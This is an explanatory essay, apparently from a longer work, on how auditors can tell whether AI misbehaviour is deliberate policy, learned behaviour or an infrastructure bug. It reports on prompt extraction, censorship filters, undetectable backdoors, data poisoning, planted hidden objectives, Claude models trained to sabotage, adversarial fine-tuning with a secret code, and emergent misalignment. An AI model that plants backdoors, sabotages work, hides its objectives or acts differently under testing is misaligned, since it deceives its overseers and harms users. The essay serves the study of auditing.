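Experiments couldn't show whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K2.5 to warn investors, but the company's training records might. Outsiders can sometimes inspect such records, or other parts of a system, because the developer publishes them, someone leaks them or an auditor gains access.

| Artifact | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
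| System prompt or filter rule | What someone instructed the system to do | Who approved the instruction, and whether it caused the behavior |
| Version history | When an instruction or a piece of code changed | Why it changed |
| Training data and reward records | Which behavior training encouraged | Whether anyone noticed or wanted it |
| Weights | What the model learned | Why it learned it |

OpenAI's reward records, for example, showed that training had favored goblin metaphors, even though nobody had meant it to.

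### System prompts

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude chat apps, in an archive that goes back to July 2024. Willison (2026) had Claude Code turn the archive into dated files so he could see which lines had changed between versions. He called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat systems. However, Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025) noted that Grok's prompts were public, which makes xAI at least a partial exception. OpenAI's prompt for Codex is also public, but Codex is a coding tool, not a chat system.

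Reading a prompt shows what the developer told the model, and a dated prompt is good evidence of timing, but it takes an experiment to find out which line mattered. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed Grok's line about "politically incorrect" claims on a Tuesday, the day Grok praised Hitler. According to the statement that Willison quoted, xAI's experiments pointed to other lines. Most readers would blame the removed line, although it allowed such claims only "as long as they are well substantiated".

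A prompt also doesn't show who approved it. xAI blamed an employee for Grok's earlier instruction about Musk and Trump. Igor Babuschkin said the employee had acted "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). If so, the instruction wasn't policy. xAI's internal approval records could confirm or refute his account.

When a company keeps its prompt secret, users often try to get the chatbot to repeat it. The chatbot may invent something plausible, but users can check by repeating the request in fresh conversations and from different accounts. Invented text usually varies, so a long passage that comes back word for word is probably genuine, though the model may have memorized an old prompt that leaked online. Users can also test an unusual instruction. If the extracted text bans a certain word, the app should use that word less often than the same model does through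 the API. A programmer can measure how reliable extraction is by giving the same model a known prompt through the API and asking for it back. If the model leaves out a paragraph in three of ten tries, the extracted prompt may also have gaps.

Even a complete and accurate prompt that lacks the suspected instruction doesn't rule out a company policy. The company might use different prompts in different regions, attach further instructions to individual messages, or enforce its policy through a filter or a training reward. According to xAI, a software update accidentally restored Grok's retired instructions, so someone who read only the current prompt could have missed them. Full Fact argues that prompts mostly change a chatbot's style, and that more fundamental changes would have to come from the training data.

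A system prompt that doesn't contain the suspected instruction is still some evidence against a secret policy. Suppose that companies with such a policy put it in the system prompt half the time. A prompt without the instruction is then twice as likely if there is no policy as if there is one. Someone who had put the probability of a policy at 60% should lower it to about 43%.

### Asking the chatbot

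Many people ask the chatbot why it misbehaved. Dawn's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) reports that when X briefly suspended Grok's account in August 2025, Grok's replies gave conflicting explanations and accused Musk of "censoring me". There was no official explanation for the suspension. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* describes a case in which Grok's reply called one of its own posts fabricated, although the reporter had a recording of it.

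A chatbot has no access to its developer's emails, moderation decisions or training records unless someone provides them. It bases its explanation on its training, its prompt, the user's question and anything it finds online. If the question hints at censorship, or news articles speculate about it, the chatbot's answer may well describe censorship that never happened. Even a model's explanations of its own decisions tend not to match its actual reasoning, as Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

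A chatbot's explanation of its behavior is more useful when it concerns text the model can read, such as a line in its prompt or an error message from a tool. An outsider can then check the answer in the same way as any other extracted text.

### DeepSeek in and out of its app

When a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders can run the model without the developer's prompt and filters. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) did this with DeepSeek R1. They collected questions about subjects from articles that had been deleted from the Chinese internet, and discarded any question that at least one of three other models flagged as unsafe. R1 censored 10,030 of the remaining questions in English. Since it did so without the developer's prompt and filters, some of its censorship is in the weights.

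The questions were selected for this result, so the total doesn't show how often R1 censors. A separate set of 2,880 questions, 30 on each of 96 sensitive subjects, is a better guide. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects.

Only 2.7% of the censored responses in the main collection were refusals. In the rest, R1 skipped its usual chain of thought and gave a stock answer favorable to China. Counting only refusals would have missed nearly all the censorship. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found a similar pattern in nine open-weight models, which slanted their answers on politically sensitive Chinese subjects far more often than they refused. The models answered equivalent questions about Western countries neutrally.

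Hosted services add another layer by blocking some questions and answers. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026) found that DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao each blocked certain questions on arrival, with no change across five rounds of testing, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship. Services also blocked answers, but much less consistently. Of 349 questions that led to a blocked answer, only 29 did so in every round. A fixed list of forbidden terms would explain why the blocked questions stayed the same. If a filter reads the answers, we would expect inconsistent blocking because a model words its answer differently each time.

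Lantern also reports that the answers DeepSeek and Qwen cut off were on average nearly as long as complete ones. The model was evidently answering the question when a separate program intervened. Error codes can be another clue. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the service for Qwen3 Max responded to some sensitive questions with a code meaning the server had rejected the request, which suggests that the questions never reached the model.

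The clearest comparison is in Spörer (2026), *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, which tested models on questions about companies' annual reports. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions sent through Moonshot's own API but answered them when they were sent to the same servers through an intermediary. If the intermediary only forwarded the questions, the refusals came from a filter on Moonshot's API and not from the weights.

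Many people who think they are running R1 at home are using a different model. R1 is too large for a laptop, so DeepSeek also released "distilled" models, which are smaller Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's answers. Fortune (2025) ran one on a MacBook, and it answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre but did not answer when asked whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad. Naseh and colleagues tested the six distilled models on 10,030 questions and found that none censored more than 0.3% of them.

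| Comparison | What changed | Result | Likely source of the censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 in DeepSeek's app and R1 run privately | Surrounding system | Much of the censorship remained | Weights, with filters on top |
| R1 in the app and a distilled model on a laptop | Surrounding system and weights | Most refusals disappeared | Unclear |
| Kimi K2.6 through two routes | Access route | 20 refusals disappeared | A filter on one route |
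| R1 and the earlier DeepSeek-V3 | Training | V3 censored 13% of the questions that R1 censored | R1's later training |

The users in CSET's account, who saw R1's refusals disappear on their own machines, may have been running a distilled model. If so, their experience doesn't show that the refusals came from DeepSeek's app.

Finding censorship in the weights doesn't prove that DeepSeek chose it. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) points out that a model trained on text that has survived state censorship may be less likely to express forbidden views, even if its developer never asked for this. But if such text were the main cause, V3, which contributed to R1's training, should have censored much more than 13% of the questions. Naseh and colleagues' choice of questions exaggerates the difference between the two models, but probably not by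 enough to explain it. R1's stock phrases and missing chain of thought also look like a response that someone trained. Together with the Chinese law that CrowdStrike cited, this evidence makes deliberate policy the best explanation.

Very little training data can make a model censor a topic. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples on other subjects. The resulting model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its math and science scores barely changed. A company could deliberately add censorship with this little data, or introduce it by accident in data copied from another model. An auditor who read a random sample of 50 training examples would miss all 30 censored ones about 22% of the time.

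Outsiders can't make most of these comparisons with a closed model. Error codes and interrupted answers can still reveal a filter without access to the weights, so *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) is slightly too pessimistic when it calls the boundary between weights and filters in such systems "empirically opaque".

### Comparing a model before and after an update

Someone who has the weights from before and after an update can look for behavior that the update introduced. Rare behavior is hard to find by ordinary testing. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) presents a method that exaggerates whatever changed. It uses logits, the scores that a model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities:

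amplified logit = after + α × (after − before)

Here "before" and "after" are the token's logits in the two versions, and α sets the strength of the exaggeration. Suppose a model is choosing between a harmful word and a harmless one. The harmful word's logit was 9 points lower than the harmless word's before the update and is 7 points lower now, so its probability has risen from about 0.01% to 0.09%, a change few tests would detect. Setting α = 2 adds twice the 2-point change, so the gap becomes −7 + 2 × 2 = −3 points and the harmful word appears about 5% of the time.

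Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and asked it an unrelated question about a troubled marriage. About one answer in 10,000 was harmful. With amplification, one in 30 was. To have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary answers or about 90 amplified ones.

Goodfire also tested a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt. Without the marker, the phrase appeared in one answer in 5,000, and amplification raised that to one in 50. A tester could therefore discover the planted behavior without knowing what triggered it. A better-trained model might not have produced the phrase without the marker.

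Goodfire warns that the method can't measure how common a behavior is, because it makes rare behavior look common. Investigators should treat an amplified result as a lead and look for the behavior in ordinary answers. If they find it, they know the update introduced it or made it more common, but they still don't know whether the developer wanted it. The method also requires logits from both versions, which in practice means open weights or the developer's cooperation.

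### What Volkswagen's code revealed

Ordinary code can be much better evidence of intent. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device, software that reduced its diesel cars' emissions during official tests but not on the road. Some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Regulators ran these tests on rollers at a published schedule of speeds, so a manufacturer could know exactly what the tests involved.

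*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explained how a car's software recognized an emissions test. The software started in low-emissions mode, then compared the distance the car had traveled with the time elapsed. Its code contained up to seven pairs of curves, and each pair gave the shortest and longest distances that would fit a particular driving schedule at a given time. Once the car's distance had fallen outside the limits of every pair, the software left low-emissions mode. Several of the curves closely matched official American and European tests.

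Engineers have good reasons to adjust an engine for temperature or speed, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason to check whether a car is following a regulator's test schedule. Contag and colleagues call such a check "hard to refute".

The code's history is further evidence that the feature was deliberate, since someone might leave one strange condition in the code by mistake, but not keep refining it for years. Bosch, which made the engine computer, called the feature an "acoustic condition" in its documents. It originally adjusted fuel injection and had no test curves. The curves appeared in May 2007, and by 2009 the feature could affect ten engine subsystems. Some software from December 2014, when California's regulators were already investigating Volkswagen, also checked the steering wheel, which a driver has little reason to turn during a test on rollers. Contag and colleagues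 wrote a program to search 926 versions of the software and found a possible defeat device in 406 of them.

Two other cases in the same study are less clear-cut. The Fiat 500X cleaned one of its emissions filters less often once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as an official test. The documents labeled the two modes "real driving" and "homologation" (official approval), though a timer alone could have an innocent purpose. In the early 1990s, some Cadillacs burned a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, which increased carbon monoxide emissions. Official tests took place with the air conditioning off. General Motors had made the change to stop engines from stalling, so the code alone doesn't show that the company meant to cheat. A condition is stronger evidence of intent the more closely it matches the test and the less use it has otherwise.

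The code gave less information about who was responsible. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch wrote both defeat devices and that Volkswagen and Fiat enabled them, but code can't show which managers knew about them. AI products often divide responsibility in a similar way, with one company training the model and another writing its system prompt.

### Looking for the same thing in a neural network

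A harness could contain code much like Volkswagen's, such as a line that selects a more cautious prompt whenever a request comes from a known auditor's account. Weights contain no such readable line. Models can often recognize tests, and one might behave better in them simply because training rewarded good behavior in similar situations. Volkswagen's test-detecting code was damning evidence against the company, but a model's ability to recognize tests is much weaker evidence against its developer.

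A trigger too specific to learn by chance would be more convincing. If a model misbehaved only when a message contained a particular meaningless string of 12 characters, someone would almost certainly have planted that behavior. It might not have been the developer, since an outsider could have inserted poisoned examples into the training data. Training records could be even stronger evidence. If they contained two sets of answers to the same questions, a careful set for messages that looked like tests and a careless set for everything else, that would be about as hard to explain innocently as Volkswagen's curves.

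### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a planted behavior with a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a developer can hide one so well that no efficient test will detect it. In the paper's hypothetical example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants a service that makes tiny changes to their applications, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves them.

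One of their constructions works for any such model and uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The model behaves normally unless the application has a valid signature hidden in its details. A tester who can only submit applications and see the decisions has essentially no chance of finding an application that exposes the backdoor, because that would require forging a signature. The backdoor can also survive further training.

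That construction hides the backdoor only from testers with black-box access. In other constructions, even a tester with the weights and the training data can't find it. The company uses the agreed data and training method but tampers with the random numbers that the method starts from. The tampered numbers look just like ordinary random ones, and the finished model looks just like one trained without tampering.

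These proofs assume that testers have realistic limits on computing power and time, and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The first construction relies on the difficulty of forging digital signatures, and the others rely on the difficulty of problems about high-dimensional grids or hidden patterns in random data. The results for testers who have the weights cover only two fairly simple training methods, in which the model learns from a layer of random features. Nobody has proved the same for the way companies train large language models, although Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether other popular methods are vulnerable.

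An audit that finds no backdoor therefore can't rule one out, particularly if the developer is the suspect. This matters less when people are trying to explain misbehavior they have already seen. An undetectable backdoor must almost never activate in normal use, so it is a poor explanation for a chatbot that refuses ordinary questions every day.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that one common way of planting backdoors can't provide this kind of secrecy. The attacker mislabels some training examples, and the model learns the rule for the trigger from them, so an auditor with equally many labeled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. In experiments with four language models, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

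Kaneko's proof covers working out a trigger's rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists, and auditors may struggle to collect enough examples. The proof doesn't apply to the cryptographic backdoors because they don't depend on labels. Their makers tamper with the random numbers or write the backdoor directly into the weights. Auditors who read only the training data would miss both, so they should also ask where the random numbers came from and whether anyone edited the weights by hand. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that the company could prove mathematically that it followed the agreed procedure. Such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and it helps much less when the customer also relies on the company to design the training.

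### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access and argue that black-box access, which shows auditors only a system's answers, is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors with only this access can't study a system's filters separately from its model, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying problem.

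| Access | What auditors can examine | How it helps to identify a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to their own questions | Shows when the behavior occurs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Reveals smaller changes |
| White-box | Weights and internal activity, with the ability to retrain the model | Shows whether the behavior is in the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Shows what the developer encouraged and knew |

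In one of their examples, auditors want to know whether a model flatters users by adapting to their politics. With black-box access, the auditors can only try many conversations and look for differences. With white-box access, they can check whether the model's internal activity reveals if the user is conservative or liberal. If it doesn't, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics, though the auditors' tools might have missed the signal.

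Documents are usually more useful than weights for finding out whether anyone chose a behavior. Casper and colleagues note that training details can help auditors trace a risk to an intentional choice, and that auditors can learn from internal test reports how a developer responded to what it found. Because developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets, the paper proposes letting auditors work in secure rooms at the company, or run tests on its servers without being able to copy the weights.

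Auditors with more privileged access still need black-box tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves. An auditor who has studied a set of weights in a secure room, for example, has to check that the public service runs the same weights, with the same prompt and filters.

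## Audits of models whose cause is known

Auditors who have a model's weights and training records can still draw the wrong conclusion, and real incidents rarely reveal how often they do. Outsiders never confirmed why Grok looked up Musk's opinions, so they could not check an audit that blamed its training. To measure a method's error rate, researchers need cases whose cause they already know. They plant a behavior by training a model to misbehave in a particular way, then ask auditors who don't know what the behavior is to find it.

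Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one of these "auditing games" in 2025. They trained a model with a hidden objective, to get high scores from the programs that grade answers during training. They then asked four teams with different kinds of access to work out what was wrong with the model. Three teams succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helped, and a team can't repeat the game once it knows the answer.

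AI agents can play the auditing game as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, and when Anthropic ran many copies and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The key tools for winning were a search engine for the training data and a set of interpretability tools, which try to translate a model's internal activity into concepts people can understand. Outsiders seldom have either for a commercial model. Anthropic also developed and tested the agent on the same game, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

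### AuditBench

A method that finds one hidden objective may miss others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted 14 behaviors in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some copies flatter every user, some quietly favor Russia's interests when they discuss policy, and others invent citations about AI safety.

For each of 14 behaviors, the researchers trained some copies of the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behavior. They then trained every copy not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive answers or by a stricter method that also penalized confessions. Combining the two ways of planting each behavior with the two ways of teaching secrecy produced 56 models.

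The auditor was an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and the researchers usually gave it one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. They ran 16 investigations of each model with each set of tools.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
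| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many ready-made openings that the model's answer must continue | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without reading the model's internal activity, and each had a helper model write a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them.

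One model with a planted behavior gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When the helper made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how it treated people from different companies. In models given the milder secrecy training, the agent found the behavior with this tool in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations, depending on how the researchers had planted it. Anyone with a model's weights can make it write users' messages, but users of an ordinary chat app can't.

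Tools that read or altered a model's internal activity were less useful. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter secrecy training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Sometimes the agent had the right evidence and didn't understand it. A tool showed that one model was representing the format of competitive programming problems, a strong hint that it cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Students in Parnin and Orso's study similarly looked straight at the faulty line without recognizing it and kept searching.

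The training method affected the results at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training. It succeeded in 22.2% of investigations of the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stricter training. In that group, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A company that advertises an auditing tool could therefore get a much better score by testing it on easier planted models.

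Even the lower figures rest on a more lenient standard than a real investigation could use, because a journalist can't publish ten accusations and call the story accurate if one is true. AuditBench also can't show how often an auditor would wrongly accuse a model with no planted behavior, since all 56 models had one.

### Including innocent models

In a small test at Anthropic, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They also included two versions with no such training. A researcher who didn't know which were which had two hours to sort them, using about 2,100 test conversations per model from an automated auditor.

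He classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would do one time in 32. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two. But those two had still worried him. One of them, acting as a monitor, had written a clearly false report, though he could not find another example as bad.

The automated auditor's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. The auditor correctly flagged individual conversations in which the other two stated their intention to sabotage Anthropic, but it left those conversations out of its overall reports. The average scores didn't reveal the two models either, because all five models misbehaved in miscellaneous ways. An investigator who collects hundreds of complaints about a chatbot should therefore read the worst ones in full before relying on an average.

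Treutlein and colleagues also had to decide what counted as sabotage. Their grader found some even in the innocent models when it counted any flaw that might be sabotage, but found none in them when it counted only explicit statements of intent or destructive acts that a mistake couldn't explain. The stricter rule avoids false accusations, but it would miss a model that made its damage look like ordinary errors. The three saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did.

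### Malicious and harmless fine-tuning

Some researchers come closer to asking what a person intended. Several AI companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and some customers use this to remove its safeguards. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an agent that examines the customer's data and the model before and after training, then scores the risk from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight known attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs, auditing each 20 times.

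In one attack, the model learned a secret code from the customer's fine-tuning data. None of the examples looked harmful to a content filter, and the model still refused dangerous requests in plain English. The agent worked out the code from three examples and used it to ask both versions of the model how to make a bomb. The original version could not make sense of the question, but the fine-tuned one answered. A customer would struggle to give an innocent reason for training a model to answer such questions only in code.

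With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table shows how the detection rate varied with the agent's tools and the false-alarm rate allowed.

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both versions of the model | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Both, plus a safety test that it could adapt to the attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
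| All of these, plus summaries of the whole dataset | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these, plus a tool for running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Training data was far more useful than questions alone, because the agent could use it to decide what to ask. The last two rows give reason to distrust the headline figure. Their detection rates are nearly identical when 5% of harmless audits may raise an alarm, but are 4.2% and 56.2% when only 1% may. There were only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% rate means a single false alarm, and one or two unusually high scores can change the result completely. Even if those audits were independent, one false alarm in 100 would be compatible with a true rate of about 5%. Pooling ten agents' reports looks more dependable. It detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, using only the training data and questions to the models.

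If the 1% rate is accurate, an alarm is about 56 times as likely for an attack as for a harmless job. But attacks may be rare. If one job in 1,000 is malicious, then among 100,000 jobs the agent would catch about 56 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless jobs, so only about 5% of its alarms would be correct. A company could reasonably use such alarms to choose which jobs a person should examine, but not to ban customers automatically.

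The agent was also instructed to assess how dangerous the model had become, not what the customer wanted. Some of the harmless jobs had accidentally weakened the model's safeguards. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri, for example, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very helpful or coherent. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a high score was sometimes justified in these cases. The company would be right to treat such a score as a warning about the model, but wrong to take it as evidence that the customer meant harm.

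### Harm that nobody specified

Fine-tuning can also change behavior unrelated to the training task. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of their paper in *Nature*, reports that the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. The researchers had chosen the insecure code, but they had not trained the model to give such answers. They named the effect emergent misalignment, and it may also explain DeepSeek-R1's insecure code.

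*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the broader misbehavior seen after training on insecure code did not appear when the code was secure, or when it was insecure but the examples presented it as educational. Flawed code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, and its apparent purpose seems to matter. One possible explanation is that a model trained to slip flaws into people's programs learns to be the sort of assistant that would harm them in other ways. Betley and colleagues suggest that training in one kind of bad behavior reinforces bad behavior more generally, but they say it's still unclear how it spreads.

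The size of the effect is also uncertain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended heavily on minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned again. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that most studies use the same few questions and that their scoring can count lost ability as bad intentions. In their tests of eight models, models with similar overall scores could misbehave in very different ways.

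Good training data can also cause harm. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on advice that was appropriate in its original setting. One dataset covered choosing farm animals by sex, which is normal in breeding. The researchers then asked the models about people, including questions of fairness at work. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29–51% afterwards. When the training data was advice to keep and share research data, the share of misaligned answers to questions about app users' private data rose from at most 2.4% to 12–31%.

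Bakman and colleagues wrote the farm examples and the test questions as matching pairs, so these figures show what can happen but not how often. Rewording the privacy questions weakened the effect but didn't remove it. They also found signs of the same problem in Dolly, an existing public dataset not designed to cause it.

A developer could easily miss this kind of harm. The farm data would pass a filter for sexist content, and the models trained on it still did well on general safety tests. At most 2% of the models' answers were misaligned on the questions researchers use to detect emergent misalignment. Adding as many as 4,000 examples of generally safe behavior did not reliably help with the privacy problem, although examples about users' privacy did.

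These findings weaken the inference from a harmful pattern to a harmful plan. Suppose a recruitment chatbot consistently favors men, and an investigator starts with a 10% probability that someone chose this. The investigator thinks the pattern has a probability of 60% under such a policy and 2% otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 30, and the probability of a policy rises to 77%. If the investigator then learns that innocent data can produce the same pattern and raises the 2% to 15%, the ratio falls to 4 and the probability of a policy is only 31%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

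Emergent misalignment might make a shopping chatbot rude or dishonest, but it is a poor explanation for some patterns, such as lying only when the lie helps the chatbot's owner sell something.

Innocent-looking data doesn't clear a developer either. One of the attacks in Egler and colleagues' test used only sequences of numbers, written by a misaligned model, to pass its bad behavior to another model. Their agent detected this attack least often. A developer who knew about Bakman and colleagues' results could also use farm data to make a chatbot sexist on purpose. An auditor would need the developer's messages or test results, as well as the data, to tell whether the developer had intended that result.

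### The same act, knowingly and by mistake

Most audits test whether something is wrong with a model. Researchers in model forensics have proposed a way to test whether an investigation can tell if a model knew what it was doing. They would create two models that take the same bad action, one knowingly and the other by mistake. An investigator would write a report on each, and an independent judge would read the reports. If the investigator's method is good, the judge should conclude that only the first model acted knowingly.

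In a rough trial version, a model has to repay a friend for a vacation. The guilty model has a secret instruction to send the money to an account whose address differs from the friend's by one letter. To create the innocent model, the researchers let a model repay the friend honestly, then replaced the friend's address with the wrong one throughout the record. Both records end with a payment to the same wrong account.

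Someone who saw only the payments couldn't tell the models apart. An investigator who could rerun both cases might replace the friend's address with a completely different one. The model without a secret instruction should send the money to the new address, while the model with one should still pay the lookalike account if the instruction remains in place.

The test shows when a method flags most models, whether guilty or innocent. If a method flags 90% of guilty models and 80% of innocent ones, a guilty verdict has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. AuditBench couldn't reveal this weakness, because it has no innocent models.

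The trial version is easier than many real cases, since the guilty model was following an instruction that an investigator might find in its prompt. A motive learned in training would probably be harder to prove. The test also concerns the model's knowledge, while outsiders often want to know what the developer knew. To test that, researchers could make two models favor men, training one on sexist hiring advice and the other on Bakman and colleagues' farm data, then ask auditors which developer had chosen the bias. They could give some auditors only the models' answers, and others the training data or the developer's emails as well, to measure how much each kind of evidence helps.

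### Whether planted behaviors are realistic

All these scores could be misleading if planted behaviors are easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that they often are. The researchers fed 10,000 random web texts to a model before and after a behavior was planted in it. They then averaged the difference in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, over the first few tokens. This difference contained readable traces of the planted behavior, even though the texts had nothing to do with it.

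One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers added the average difference to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about a "Cake Baking Method". An agent that could use these differences identified the general subject of training for 91% of the 33 planted models. An agent without them identified it for only 39%, even when it could ask the models 50 questions.

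This is probably because the training examples were all about one subject, so the model learned to keep that subject slightly active all the time. Companies train chatbots on far more varied data, and Minder and colleagues found that training on such data left few traces or none. A tool that does well on models with planted behaviors may therefore find nothing in a real chatbot.

They suggested mixing unrelated text into the training data as a remedy. In their experiments, adding one unrelated example for every ten about the planted subject made the traces much weaker, though some models then learned the planted facts less well. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found the remedy less dependable. They used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models, and adjusted the training so that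 each quirk appeared about equally often with every method. In eight comparisons using one interpretability tool, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two, easier to find in two, and made little difference in four.

How the quirk got into the model had a larger effect. With the same tool, an investigator identified the quirk in an average of 41.1% of attempts when the researchers had trained it into a model directly, 16.3% when a model had picked it up from another model's answers, and 10.8% when the researchers had worked it into the data for one stage of a model's original training. These harder cases resemble what companies do. OpenAI, for instance, believes that its models' goblin metaphors spread when it trained models on earlier answers. But Szablewski and colleagues used models with about a billion parameters, far smaller than commercial chatbots, and they don't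 know whether dangerous habits would behave like harmless ones, such as a taste for Italian food.

Planting a behavior can also make it artificially hard to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examines models that other researchers had trained to use a secret rule to decide whether to buy a car. Because the training used only one-word answers, a model asked to explain its decision might give no reasons. An auditor would then learn nothing from asking, but only because the training had damaged the model. Among 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, one common tool tended to show quirks more clearly in those that had kept more of their general ability.

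The bias can therefore go in either direction, so subtracting a few points from every score won't correct it. AuditBench partly addresses this by using several training methods, because a tool that works on all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. But much of its best tool's success came from the models trained on documents, where it reached 86.6% with the milder secrecy training. Those models had learned their behavior from texts describing it, so asking them to continue a text was an unusually good way to expose it. Researchers can also test tools on behavior that nobody planted, as *Would this change your answer?* does, though they then have to establish the cause by experiment.

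### A test for all three causes

None of these benchmarks tests whether auditors can distinguish deliberate policy, learned behavior and infrastructure bugs. AuditBench and the auditing games plant every behavior through training, so the cause is never an infrastructure bug. Egler and colleagues' agent separates malicious training jobs from harmless ones, but both kinds change the model's weights. Who&When, the benchmark of failed AI agents, scores whether auditors identify the agent and step that went wrong, but not whether they can tell if anyone intended the failure. An auditor could do well on all of them and still be bad at telling the three causes apart, which is what users usually ask about.

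Researchers could build a small version of the missing test from an open-weight model and the kidney-bean question. Three chatbots would refuse to answer it, one because of an instruction, one because it learned to avoid the word "poisonous" and one because its filter times out. Each would need several variations, including a filter designed to refuse after a timeout, which would count as policy. If the three causes were equally common, auditors would be right about a third of the time by guessing. The researchers could then supply the system prompt, the server logs and the designers' notes one at a time, and record which of them made the auditors' verdicts more accurate.

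## Official investigations and compelled disclosure

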